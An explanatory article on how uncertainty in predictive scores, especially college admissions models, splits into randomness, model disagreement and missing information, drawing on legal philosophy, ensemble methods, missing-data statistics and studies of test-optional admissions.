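A decision against someone may need more justification than a bet. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this issue in 1977 with a hypothetical case about a rodeo, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Only 499 of the 1,000 spectators paid. The organisers issued no paper tickets, and no witness can identify who paid. The organisers sue one spectator. Civil courts commonly require a "preponderance of the evidence", which many scholars interpret as a probability above 50%. The probability that a randomly chosen spectator did not pay is 50.1%, so the organisers should apparently win. Most people find this unacceptable. The same evidence would win a case against every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

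Like the applicants in the nine-and-one pool, each spectator belongs to one of two groups, and the uncertainty comes entirely from missing information. If 900 of the 1,000 spectators had not paid, the probability that any one spectator had not paid would be 90%, but the objection would remain.

A few scholars defend verdicts based on such statistics. They argue that our preference for witnesses is a bias, since eyewitness and fingerprint evidence is often unreliable, and that using statistics should make verdicts more accurate overall. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the arithmetic supports them. With 900 gatecrashers, finding everyone liable would produce 100 mistakes, while finding nobody liable would produce 900. In Cohen's original case, the totals are much closer, at 499 and 501. Defenders can also say that all evidence relies on groups to some extent. For example, we trust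 a witness who had a clear view because people with a clear view are usually right.

The legal scholar Dale Nance replies that a high probability is not enough. The evidence must also be reasonably complete, meaning that it includes what one would expect from a conscientious investigation. This is close to requiring a certain weight as well as a certain probability. David Kaye, another legal scholar, argues that a court should be suspicious of a plaintiff who offers only a statistic, and should lower the probability accordingly. But in the rodeo case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the lack of evidence is part of the example and may be nobody's fault.

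Other scholars object that the probability is too unstable, since one credible witness could overturn it. This low weight does not fully explain why people object to the verdict, because new evidence could change almost any verdict, and the 50.1% would be no more convincing if we knew that no more evidence would ever appear.

Nance's argument is stronger when the decision maker already has the missing evidence, as it would be if a rodeo organiser had a box of receipts with names on them and sued a spectator without looking inside. College admission differs from a lawsuit, since a rejection does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing and a college with limited places has to turn some people away. A group frequency may also be a good reason to read one file before another. But a college that rejects an applicant without opening a letter that could have changed the result is like that organiser, because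 it can't say that the evidence was unavailable.

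## What do standard uncertainty estimates show, and what do they miss?

Many methods attach an uncertainty estimate to each prediction, and some divide it into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The best-known way to divide it compares the predictions of several models. When a college scores applicants, this comparison can show that there were too few training cases to determine a score, but it can't show that the score leaves out something important, such as a letter that the model didn't use.

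### Measuring disagreement between models

The developers first train an ensemble. In a deep ensemble, the members are neural networks that learn from the same cases but start from different random parameters. In a bootstrap ensemble, each member learns from its own random sample of the original cases, in which some cases appear several times and others not at all. Every member then predicts the outcome of the new case, and the developers turn the predictions into three numbers:

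1. They average the members' probabilities and take the entropy of the average as the total uncertainty.
2. They calculate the entropy of each member's own prediction and take the mean of these entropies as the aleatoric uncertainty.
3. They subtract the aleatoric uncertainty from the total and call the difference epistemic.

For a yes/no outcome with probability p, the entropy in bits is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If the N members give probabilities p₁ to p_N, with average p̄, then

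Total = H(p̄)

Aleatoric = (1/N) · Σ H(pᵢ)

Epistemic = H(p̄) − (1/N) · Σ H(pᵢ)

The table shows the results for three invented applicants and an ensemble of three models.

| Applicant | Members' predictions | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Q | 10%, 30%, 50% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| R | 0%, 0%, 90% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

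For applicant Q, the members' entropies are 0.47, 0.88 and 1 bit. Their mean is 0.78 bits, which leaves 0.10 bits of the total as the epistemic part. All three applicants have the same average prediction and the same total entropy, but the epistemic part is zero when the members agree and grows as their predictions diverge.

Variance can be split the same way. For applicant Q, the total variance of 0.21 is the sum of 0.18, the average of the members' own variances, and 0.03, the variance of their predictions. This is the law of total variance again, with averages taken over models instead of over the possible contents of a file.

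### An ensemble on the 30% example

Suppose the developers train a bootstrap ensemble on 100,000 past applicants from each group in the 30% example. The inputs still don't include the files, so every member estimates that about 30% of such applicants do well. These estimates typically differ from 30% by only 0.14 percentage points, and the epistemic part is less than 0.00001 bits.

| Group | Total | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate | Bits that reading the file would remove |
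|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0 |

The calculation counts the uncertainty from group A's unread files as randomness. Adding ensemble members wouldn't help, because none of them would have access to the files. The result also doesn't depend much on the training set being huge. Even with 40 past applicants per group, the epistemic part would be only about 0.02 bits.

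A staff member who took "aleatoric" to mean "irreducible" would conclude that opening any of these files would waste time, but that is true only in group B. If the college required staff to read a file whenever epistemic uncertainty was high, nobody would read any files. The estimate does correctly show that more past records of the same kind would not change the score.

### Other methods

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, describe the main alternatives to ensembles. Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution over a network's parameters, update it using the training data, and average predictions over many plausible parameter settings. The exact calculation is too hard for large networks, so developers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of a single network during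 both training and prediction, so repeated runs give different answers. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the best parameters found. Developers can apply the entropy formulas to the resulting predictions as they would to an ensemble's.

Some networks predict both an expected value and a variance for a numerical outcome. If the outcome is an exam mark, the variance estimates how far marks vary around the expected mark. Evidential methods train one network to output a distribution over possible predictions, which avoids the need to train several.

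Conformal prediction produces a range or list of outcomes that includes the true one at a chosen rate, whatever model the developers use. It is not designed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In the 30% example, a list that is right 90% of the time must contain both "does well" and "does not do well" for every applicant, because "does not do well" alone would be right only 70% of the time.

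None of these methods can distinguish group A from group B, because they all rely on the recorded inputs and outcomes, which follow the same pattern in both groups.

### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles also count errors as randomness when all their members make the same error, just as they do with the effects of missing inputs. Jiménez and colleagues show this in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They generated data from a curve whose shape and noise they knew. The curve bends sharply on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. They then trained a deep ensemble in which each network predicted both a mean and a variance.

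On the left, the networks failed to follow the bends, partly because of regularisation, which keeps a network's formula simple so that it doesn't memorise its training cases. The epistemic estimate there was low when it should have been high, and the aleatoric estimate was much too high when it should have been close to zero.

This happens because a network learns its variance from the squared gaps between its predictions and the outcomes. Suppose the true noise has a variance of 0.01 and every network misses the curve by 0.5 in the same direction. The average squared gap is 0.5² + 0.01 = 0.26, so each network learns a variance of 0.26, all of which is counted as noise. The epistemic estimate is zero because the networks all make the same prediction.

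Jiménez and colleagues also tested how much of the remaining epistemic uncertainty an ensemble captures. They generated 20 datasets from the same curve and trained 10 networks on each. They used the spread of all 200 predictions as the reference, since it reflects both the choice of training cases and the random start of each network. An ordinary deep ensemble of 10 networks trained on one dataset captured only the effect of the random start. The other methods they tested also gave estimates below the reference, including bootstrap ensembles, which do vary the training cases.

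They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking separately for shared errors, for example by testing the model on cases held back from training. This is sensible advice, but following it would not reveal the unread files. Like Gruber and colleagues, they classify any uncertainty that remains given the model's inputs as aleatoric, so even a perfect estimate by their standard would label all 0.88 bits in group A aleatoric. Testing on held-back cases would show no error either, because the score is calibrated in both groups.

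Young's experiments show that disagreement within an ensemble can have little to do with epistemic uncertainty. One experiment uses the invented world in which a hidden number determines outcomes of a kind absent from the training cases. In the version with 10% noise, learning the hidden number would remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem and repeated the experiment ten times. Disagreement averaged 0.33 bits early in training and 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits.

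The networks disagreed early on because their starting parameters were random. Training removed the disagreement by moving every network towards the same best answer, 50%. To reflect the real uncertainty, half the ensemble would have had to predict 90% and the other half 10%, but training steers every network away from both predictions because either would be badly wrong half the time.

Disagreement can also be too high. Young trained linear models with 60 parameters on 20 cases. Twenty cases can determine only 20 of the 60 directions in which the parameters can vary. In the other 40, the parameters keep their random starting values. The disagreement then depends on how widely the developers spread those starting values, and doubling the spread quadruples the variance of the predictions. Young considers these two experiments opposite extremes, with most practical ensembles in between.

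### How close are the estimates to the truth?

Even a perfect Bayesian calculation gives only a forecast of how much uncertainty will disappear. For the possibly bent coin, where every bias was equally likely, the next toss has a total entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy over all the possible biases is 0.72 bits. By the formulas, the epistemic part is the difference, 0.28 bits. But many tosses will remove almost the whole bit if the coin has two heads, and none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.28 is an average over the possible biases, based on what the person believes before tossing.

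Bickford Smith and colleagues make the same point about models. They define reducible uncertainty as the expected fall in uncertainty if the developers collected unlimited further data in a stated way. The entropy formulas can only estimate this, using the model's own simulation of future data. In two simple simulations where the researchers could calculate the right answer, the epistemic estimates improved as the number of training cases grew, but were often far off when there were few, which is when developers most need them.

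Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested 17 methods of estimating uncertainty against known answers. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated new numerical outcomes from formulas and noise they chose. They varied the type of formula, the noise and the coverage of the training data to produce 312 tasks, and ran each ten times. They then measured the correlation between each method's ranking of cases by uncertainty and the true ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

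The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. True epistemic uncertainty had two parts: the spread of the formulas still plausible given the data, and the gap between the model's prediction and the centre of that spread. Every method's estimates correlated more strongly with the spread alone than with the two parts together, which supports Jiménez and colleagues' argument that these methods miss the model's errors.

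The benchmark doesn't test for missing inputs. The researchers generated each outcome from the recorded inputs plus noise, so no relevant information was missing. A method could score 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty on this benchmark and still treat all uncertainty that could be reduced by reading an unread letter as noise.

Wizgall and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of judging an epistemic estimate by whether it rises on unfamiliar cases. They trained the methods on white wines and checked whether their estimates could identify red ones. The methods that did this best also did best in the main benchmark. But when they compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the two rankings had little or no relation to each other. Success at detecting one kind of unfamiliar case is therefore weak evidence that an epistemic estimate is accurate.

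Another criticism is that the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post, reports that Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods they tested. If so, a high "epistemic" estimate usually shows that a case is uncertain, but not which kind of uncertainty it has. Wizgall and colleagues found the problem less severe. Their deep ensemble's estimates had a correlation of 0.36, close to the average of 0.42 between the true values in their benchmark when they counted only the spread as epistemic. For one method based on decision trees, however, the correlation was 1.00, so its two estimates ranked the cases in the same order. The studies also covered different tasks, as Mucsányi and colleagues tested image classification and Wizgall and colleagues predicted numbers.

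The aleatoric and epistemic estimates are connected partly by arithmetic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two. Suppose five models give an applicant an average chance of 1%. The epistemic share is largest when four of them predict 0% and the fifth predicts 5%. The total uncertainty is then 0.081 bits, of which 0.057 are aleatoric and 0.024 epistemic, so the epistemic share can't exceed about 29%. With 100 models, one could predict 100% and the rest 0%, and all of the uncertainty would be epistemic.

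The limit matters most for very confident predictions, which larger networks tend to make. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers of four sizes, from 4 million to 41 million parameters. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest, and rose when more models were added to the ensemble. A selective college that gives most applicants a score near zero would face the same problem. A low epistemic share could partly reflect how few models the college trained.

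### What the estimates are good for

An inaccurate estimate can still help developers choose which data to collect. In active learning, developers have many cases with unknown outcomes and can find out only some of them. They can pick the cases with the highest total entropy, or those where the epistemic part of that entropy is highest. In Bickford Smith and colleagues' experiments, picking by the epistemic part produced better models, even though total entropy better estimated how much uncertainty would eventually disappear.

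Applicants P and R in the first table illustrate a possible reason. Both have a total uncertainty of 0.88 bits, but the models agree about P, so P's outcome would provide little evidence about which model to trust. They disagree sharply about R, so R's outcome would be strong evidence against at least one of them. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that the epistemic part works because it tracks how much the model would learn from the next observation, which matters more here than the long-run total. This is a good reason to use disagreement to choose training cases, but not to choose which files to open, because the models can agree completely about an applicant whose file would change the prediction.

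Another approach is to train a model to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that no calculation using only a model's final probabilities can separate them, because different mixtures of ignorance and ambiguity can produce the same probabilities. They therefore give the model two extra outputs with separate parameters. One predicts the size of the model's errors, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and the other predicts how much human annotators disagree about a case, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Across five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions less accurate.

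Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that low correlation does not prove that each output measures the right thing. Errors can also come from chance. In the 30% example, the average gap between the score and the outcome (0 or 1) is 0.42 in both groups, so an output trained on errors would be the same for both. The method also needs several people to label each case, but an admissions record usually contains only one decision.

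### What changes when a college retrains its model

Disagreement between models shows how much a person's result depends on incidental choices in training. Equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Jinsook Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, measured this effect at a selective, engineering-focused US university that uses a model to decide which applications its staff review first.

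Lee and colleagues had 59,833 applications from four years. They trained models on the first three years to predict admission, then ranked the 15,540 applicants from the fourth. The models used data from the application form but not uploaded files such as transcripts and recommendation letters. The researchers trained the model 1,000 times, each time on a new bootstrap sample of the same past applicants, and recorded who ranked in the top 20%, the group the admissions office wants to read first. They assume that an applicant whose file is read late can lose a place because the class may already be full.

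To measure how stable each applicant's result was, they used self-consistency, the probability that two of the models, picked at random, agree about whether the applicant belongs in the top group. If M₁ of the M models place an applicant there and M₀ do not, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2M₀M₁ / (M(M − 1))

If 800 of the 1,000 models put an applicant in the top group, the applicant's self-consistency is 0.68. The researchers called a result consistent if its self-consistency was at least 0.95, which requires about 97.5% of the models to agree.

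By this standard, 9% of applicants were consistently in the top group and 60% were consistently outside it. The researchers call the results for the other 31% arbitrary. Since each model puts 20% of applicants in the top group, more than half of the people on any one model's list could have been left off it with a different training sample. The threshold is strict enough that a result counts as arbitrary even when 97% of the models placed the applicant in the top group. But the finding still shows that more than 44,000 past applications were not enough to produce a stable ranking near the cut-off.

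The researchers also removed 12 inputs about race and ethnicity, because the US Supreme Court had ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. The overall quality of the top group, as they measured it, hardly changed. The share of its members whom the university had admitted or waitlisted rose from 47% to 49%, and the group's average test percentile rose from 97.0 to 97.8. The share from under-represented minorities fell from 53% to 20%. Individual results also became less stable, with 5% of applicants consistently in the top group, 53% consistently outside it and 42% arbitrary.

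An earlier version of the study, *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024), compares the effect of retraining with the effect of changing the inputs. If the average disagreement among the original models is set to 1, it is 1.39 among models without race data and 1.66 in a mixture of 500 models of each type. Retraining alone would account for about 1.20 of the mixture's disagreement, the average of 1 and 1.39. The rest, just over a quarter of the total, comes from the change of inputs and would not appear in an ensemble whose members all use the same inputs.

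A college could make its ranking more stable by averaging many models, an approach Lee and colleagues suggest for further research. The averaged ranking would depend much less on which past applicants happened to be in a training sample, but it would still leave out the recommendation letters, as all 1,000 models did. Considering the letters might move an applicant into the top 20% even if every model had ranked them outside it.

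## How can the uncertainty due to missing inputs be measured?

To measure how much unread letters add to the uncertainty of a score, developers need some cases in which they know what the letters say. The estimates they can make depend on whether the input is missing for some people, only at the moment of decision, or for everyone.

### Three situations

A college that lets applicants choose whether to send test scores has scores for only some of them. A college that has recommendation letters for all its past applicants may have to decide on a new applicant before their letters arrive. An admissions model may also never have used letters for any applicant.

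| When the input is missing | What developers can estimate |
|---|---|
| For some cases | The input's effect among people who have it, and among the others only if the developers know why it is missing |
| Only at the time of decision | How far the score would probably move, which they can test by hiding the input in complete past cases |
| Always | Only wide limits, until someone collects the input for a sample of cases |

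The score itself sets the limits. Suppose the score is 30% and the cut-off is 50%. Reading the files might change no predictions, as in group B of the 30% example. It could change at most 60% of them, because if more than 60% of the files raised the probability to 50% or higher, the average would exceed 30%. The variance that the files could remove is between 0 and 0.21.

To get a better estimate, the college could have staff rate the letters of 500 past applicants. It should choose the applicants at random, since a sample of borderline applicants would show only how much letters matter for them. If the true hard confidence were 75%, an estimate from 500 applicants would typically be off by about 2 percentage points. But a rating leaves out some of what a letter contains, so the sample would probably understate the effect of reading the letters.

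### Comparing models with and without the input

When a sample has every input recorded, the simplest method is to train one model with the input in question and one without it, then compare their errors on cases held back from training. Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues (2024), in *Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores*, made a similar comparison for Dartmouth College, though without held-back cases. They used high-school grades and scores on the SAT, a standardised admissions test, to predict students' first-year grades. High-school grades alone explained 9% of the variation in first-year grades, SAT scores alone explained 22%, and the two together explained 25%.

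For a model that has only high-school grades, adding the SAT score cuts the unexplained variation from 91% to 75%, a reduction of about 18%. For a model that already has the SAT score, adding high-school grades cuts it from 78% to 75%, a reduction of about 4%.

These figures cover only students who enrolled. In a follow-up paper, *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) point out that students admitted with low test scores usually had other strengths, which would make the scores look less predictive than they are. The SAT might explain more of the variation if every applicant had enrolled.

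Such a comparison also gives only an average. If developers tested both models on all 2,000 applicants in the 30% example, the mean squared error would be 0.21 without the files and 0.15 with them, but this wouldn't show that the whole improvement comes from group A. To see that, the developers would have to calculate the squared gap between the two models' scores for each applicant. They could then train another model to predict this gap from the recorded inputs, and use it for new applicants whose files nobody has read.

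### Filling in plausible values

Imputation means filling in a missing value with an estimate. Filling in a single value hides the uncertainty. For example, most applicants in group A have weak files, so a program that always filled in the most common value would give everyone in the group a 10% chance of doing well, even though 30% of them will.

Multiple imputation keeps the uncertainty by drawing many values for the missing input. The developers first use complete cases to estimate how likely each value is for someone with the same recorded inputs. They then draw a value at random from that distribution, run the full model on the completed case, and repeat. For an applicant in group A, about 250 of 1,000 draws would be strong files with a prediction of 90%, and about 750 would be weak files with a prediction of 10%. The predictions average 30%, and their variance is 0.12, which is the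 amount of uncertainty that reading the file would remove. For an applicant in group B, all 1,000 predictions would be 30%.

Statisticians developed the method mainly for gaps in training data, where they complete the dataset several times and train a model on each version. Hanada, Takada and colleagues (2018), in *Interval-based Prediction Uncertainty Bound Computation in Learning with Missing Values*, warn that the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of the missing values, which is hard to choose because the reason they are missing is usually unknown. Their alternative needs only a range for each missing value, such as an age between 20 and 40, and calculates limits on what a model trained on any values in those ranges could predict. The same idea applied to an unread file would give a range of 10% to 90% in group A and exactly 30% in group B. It avoids guessing probabilities,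 but it doesn't show how likely the ends of the range are.

### Soft and hard confidence

Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Missing Value Uncertainty*, turn the spread of predictions into a measure for people who must decide whether to collect the missing values. They start from the distribution of predictions that a full model would give over all the possible values of the missing inputs, and calculate two numbers:

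Soft confidence = the highest average probability of any class

Hard confidence = the highest share of the predictions that favour any one class

In group A, the average probability of not doing well is ¼ × 10% + ¾ × 90% = 70%, and three-quarters of the possible files lead to a prediction of not doing well. In group B, the probability is 70% for every file, so they all lead to that prediction.

| Group | Soft confidence | Hard confidence |
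|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.70 | 1 |

Soft confidence is the probability that the prediction is correct, and it depends only on the average. A hard confidence of 1 means that the missing inputs wouldn't change the prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong. In group B, it will be wrong for 30% of applicants, and the information in the files can't lower that rate.

Hard confidence counts only the cases that cross the cut-off. If the programme admitted only people with at least a 95% chance, hard confidence would be 1 in group A as well, even though a strong file still raises the probability from 30% to 90%. Hard confidence also leaves out how serious each mistake would be and how much the missing input costs to obtain, both of which matter when deciding whether to collect it.

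Drawing values is slow when the missing input is complicated, such as half of a photograph. Burnett and colleagues therefore propose a direct estimator. They train an ordinary model on complete cases, then hide some inputs in each case and train a second model to use the remaining inputs to predict the distribution of the first model's predictions, without estimating the hidden ones. For applicants like those in group A, the second model would learn from many examples that the first model predicts 90% about a quarter of the time and 10% otherwise. The version they tested describes the distribution with a standard family of curves, which could only approximate two separate peaks like these.

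The researchers also propose a calibration test. Developers hide inputs in complete cases, sort the cases into bins by hard confidence, then reveal the inputs and count how many predictions stay the same. If a bin's average hard confidence is 75% but 80% of its predictions stay the same, the gap is 5 percentage points. The missing value calibration error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. A useless model that gave everyone the same prediction would pass the test, because its predictions would never change, so the researchers also report accuracy.

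The direct estimator did well on some tasks and poorly on others. In one experiment, Burnett and colleagues hid the top or bottom half of photographs of faces. For recognising blond hair, the direct estimator's calibration error was 0.6 points after a final adjustment, about the same as for a method that generated 30 plausible completions of each picture. The direct estimator took about a second per picture, while the other method took an hour and a half. For recognising a smile, the direct estimator's error was about 7 points and its accuracy fell from 93% to 77%, while the slower method had an error below 2 points and an accuracy of 86%. The direct estimator beat simpler methods on two of three other image datasets. On the third, which contained handwritten digits, its error was 3.5 points, compared with 0.3 for a simple rule of thumb.

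All of these experiments used complete training data and images with artificial gaps. A college could use the estimator if it had letters for its past applicants in a form a model could read, but not if it had never recorded the letters.

### Why prediction intervals can fail for some people

For a numerical outcome such as an exam mark, developers can use conformal prediction to put an interval around each prediction. They hold back some past cases, check how far the model's predictions miss, and make the intervals wide enough to cover, say, 90% of those cases. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proves that if developers fill in missing inputs first, the intervals still cover 90% of new cases on average, whatever the reason for the gaps and for almost any way of filling them in. But coverage can be much lower among people who are missing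 a particular combination of inputs.

Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 marks when it has a student's test score and 5 marks when it doesn't. If 20% of students have no test score, an interval of 5.6 marks either side of the prediction covers 90% of all students. It covers 94% of those with a test score but only 74% of those without one. To cover 90% of each group, the interval should extend 4.9 marks either side for students with a test score and 8.2 marks for those without.

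Zaffran and colleagues recommend giving the model indicators of which inputs are missing, so that it can learn to widen its intervals. This may not be enough, because the number of possible patterns of missing inputs doubles with each added input. Ten inputs have 1,024 patterns, most of which will be rare in the training data. In their simulations with ten inputs, the model had these indicators, but its intervals hardly widened and coverage fell as more values went missing.

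One remedy is to copy the new person's gaps onto the held-back cases. If a new student has no test score, the developers hide the test scores of the held-back past students too, measure the prediction errors, and use them to set the width of the new student's prediction interval. One version uses only past cases whose existing gaps are among the new person's. Another uses all past cases, but some then have more gaps than the new person, so the intervals can be too wide.

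The researchers tested this on 28,855 trauma patients, using seven inputs to predict the level of platelets, which help blood clot. The ordinary method's predicted ranges contained the true level for at least 90% of patients overall, but for less than 90% of those with complete records. Copying the gaps brought the share closer to 90% for every pattern of missing inputs they checked.

The proof that this works for each pattern of missing inputs assumes that inputs go missing at random, as when a measuring device fails, and that a gap gives no further information about the outcome. Neither assumption holds when people choose what to leave out.

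### Why the value is missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, following work by Donald Rubin in 1976:

- Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any of the inputs, as when an office loses one file in ten by accident.
- They are missing at random if the chance depends only on what is recorded. For example, some schools might rarely send letters, but the college knows each applicant's school, and within a school the gaps are unrelated to what the letters say.
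- They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the hidden value itself, even among people with the same recorded inputs. This happens when applicants withhold low test scores.

The recorded data alone generally can't show whether values are missing at random or not at random, because the difference depends on values nobody recorded. To tell which is the case, developers need outside knowledge or some of the missing values.

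When Dartmouth made test scores optional, 46% of applicants chose not to have theirs considered. Some had sent their scores before asking the college to ignore them, so Dartmouth's researchers could later look up about 5,000 of the 26,000 scores that admissions officers hadn't used. Sacerdote and colleagues found that applicants were much more likely to submit higher scores. McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023), in *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, found the same tendency at 50 major US colleges.

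The 5,000 scores may not have been typical of the 26,000, so Sacerdote and colleagues weighted them using earlier years in which everyone had to submit a score. Suppose 10% of applicants in those years scored within a certain 50-point band. We would then expect 5,700 of the 57,000 later applicants to score in that band. If 2,700 of them submitted their scores, about 3,000 withheld them, and if the researchers can see 600 of those withheld scores, each gets a weight of five. This assumes that applicants' scores, submitted or not, were distributed the same way in both periods. That may be only roughly true, because the number of applicants had risen by 35% and the international share had risen from 17% to 24%.

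We can use the same assumption to estimate the error from imputation. The average score was 1421 when scores were required and 1465 among submitters when scores were optional. If the true average stayed at 1421, the withheld scores must have averaged about 1370, so filling in the submitters' average would be about 95 points too high. Predicting the missing scores from high-school grades would only partly reduce this error, because among applicants with equal grades, the lower scorers would still be more likely to withhold. Drawing many values for each missing score wouldn't solve the problem either, because all the draws would come from the submitters' distribution.

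In theory, the gap should almost disappear. If a college treats every withheld score as the average of the withheld scores, anyone above that average gains by submitting. That lowers the average for the rest, and the process repeats until only the lowest scorers withhold. But in the laboratory experiments described in *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores*, disclosure was incomplete and selective. People were more likely to report their scores if they were higher, and less likely if the school interpreted a missing score favourably.

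Applicants may also misjudge which scores would help them. Dartmouth compares each score with those at the applicant's school, so a score of 1400 can be impressive from a school where scores are low. Cascio and colleagues found that among less-advantaged applicants with scores between 1450 and 1490, the college admitted 7.4% of those who let it use their scores and 2% of those who didn't. The two groups may have differed in other ways that might explain part of the gap. But a model that treated every withheld score as low would misjudge many of these applicants. The researchers estimate that about 1,000 less-advantaged applicants a year withheld scores above 1400.

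What applicants withhold also depends on how the college decides. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) give the example of a college that accepts either the SAT or the ACT. Suppose it would like to accept people who took only the ACT and did well, but to reject people with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. Once applicants know this, those with a low SAT score will hide it, so the college can't tell the two groups apart and has to accept both or reject both. Krishnaswamy and colleagues design models in which reporting more never hurts an applicant, so applicants have no reason to hide anything. However, these models can reject some people whom the college would have liked to accept.

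Gaps in medical records can also be informative because doctors choose which tests to order. Suppose doctors order a blood test for the 200 of 1,000 patients who look ill, and 20% of those tested later deteriorate, compared with 2% of the others. A model that filled in the missing results from those of tested patients would treat 800 mostly healthy people as if their doctors had been worried about them. The missing test reflects a doctor's judgement, which may not be recorded anywhere else.

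Measures of missing-input uncertainty are also less reliable if developers assume the wrong kind of gap. Burnett and colleagues trained their estimator on maps from a computer game, hiding mostly empty regions, and then tested it with mostly occupied regions hidden. Its calibration error was 13.6 points, compared with 5.3 points when the training gaps matched the test gaps and 8.6 points when the training gaps were random. The researchers suggest training with random gaps if nobody knows what the real gaps will be like.

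### What a missingness indicator can repair

Developers often add a missingness indicator, an extra input that is 1 if a value is missing and 0 if it isn't. In the medical example, the model could then learn that 2% of untested patients deteriorate, and its scores for them would be right on average. An indicator could also help predict grades when test scores are optional. At Dartmouth, students who had withheld their scores had first-year grades at the 31st percentile on average. Higher Ed Dive reports that McManus and colleagues also found lower grades among students who had withheld their scores.

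The indicator makes the average more accurate for applicants who withhold a score, but it doesn't recover the missing score. Two applicants who withheld scores of 1250 and 1500 would get the same prediction if their other inputs were the same, and the spread between them would remain as missing-input uncertainty.

It can also stop working when behaviour changes. If the hospital began testing everyone who arrived on a weekday, a missing test would no longer mean that a doctor had seen no reason for concern. If a college marked down applicants who withheld their scores, more of them would submit, and those who still withheld would differ from the group in the training data. A college that did this would also break its promise that tests were optional.

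A single indicator can also mix up two kinds of gap, because it is 1 for both. Leng, Tsekhmistrenko and colleagues (2026), in *NANO*, separate values that exist but were not recorded from values that don't exist. For example, a customer whom a company has never contacted has no "time since previous contact", and an applicant who never took the SAT has no score. Only the unrecorded values create missing-input uncertainty.

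An indicator also does not guarantee that intervals will be wide enough for every pattern of missing inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (Zaffran, Josse and colleagues, 2024) proves that a method which guaranteed this without assumptions about the data would usually have to give uselessly wide intervals for rare patterns. In simulations, an improved version of the paper's method kept its coverage when values were missing not at random. It lost coverage when the fact that a value was missing helped to predict the outcome, as in the medical example, unless the filled-in values were accurate. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over everyone who lacks a given input, but not for each combination of missing inputs.

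### Language models with part of the text removed

A language model can read a file with missing pages and still give a fluent answer. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty rises when information is missing, as it should. He took 400 factual questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and cut the passages to various lengths or removed them. He asked gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, each question ten times at each length.

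Van Buuren calculated two measures from the ten answers. Confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one, and entropy measured how widely the answers were spread. If the answers split evenly between two options, confidence is 50% and entropy is 1 bit. If five answers agree and the other five all differ from them and from one another, confidence is still 50%, but entropy is about 2.2 bits.

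As he removed more text, accuracy fell and entropy rose, while confidence fell much more slowly. The contrast was sharpest for 148 questions he had selected because the answer depended on the passage. Without the passage, the model answered 5% of them correctly, with an average confidence of 52%. He chose these questions partly by their entropy, which favours entropy in the comparison, but entropy also predicted accuracy better than confidence did across all 400 questions. Even so, entropy explained only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy when the model had part of a passage.

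For 41 of the 400 questions, the model answered correctly with the passage but gave the same wrong answer every time without it. For example, without a passage about American football, it always answered that AFC stands for Asian Football Confederation. This resembles filling in the most common value for everyone in group A. The entropy of these answers was zero, so asking again would not have revealed the problem. Van Buuren detected it only because he had the passages and could compare the answers with and without them.

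## How much of the uncertainty in real scores comes from missing information?

Nobody has directly measured how much of the uncertainty in college admissions scores comes from missing information. The developers of one admissions model suspected that much of the uncertainty in its scores came from documents it didn't use. When researchers added essays and letters to a similar model, its predictions improved only slightly, but their methods were too simple to capture much of a letter's content. Results for other outcomes are mixed. One well-chosen question greatly improves predictions of who will have a child, but thousands of survey answers explain little of the variation in teenagers' school grades.

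### An admissions model without the letters

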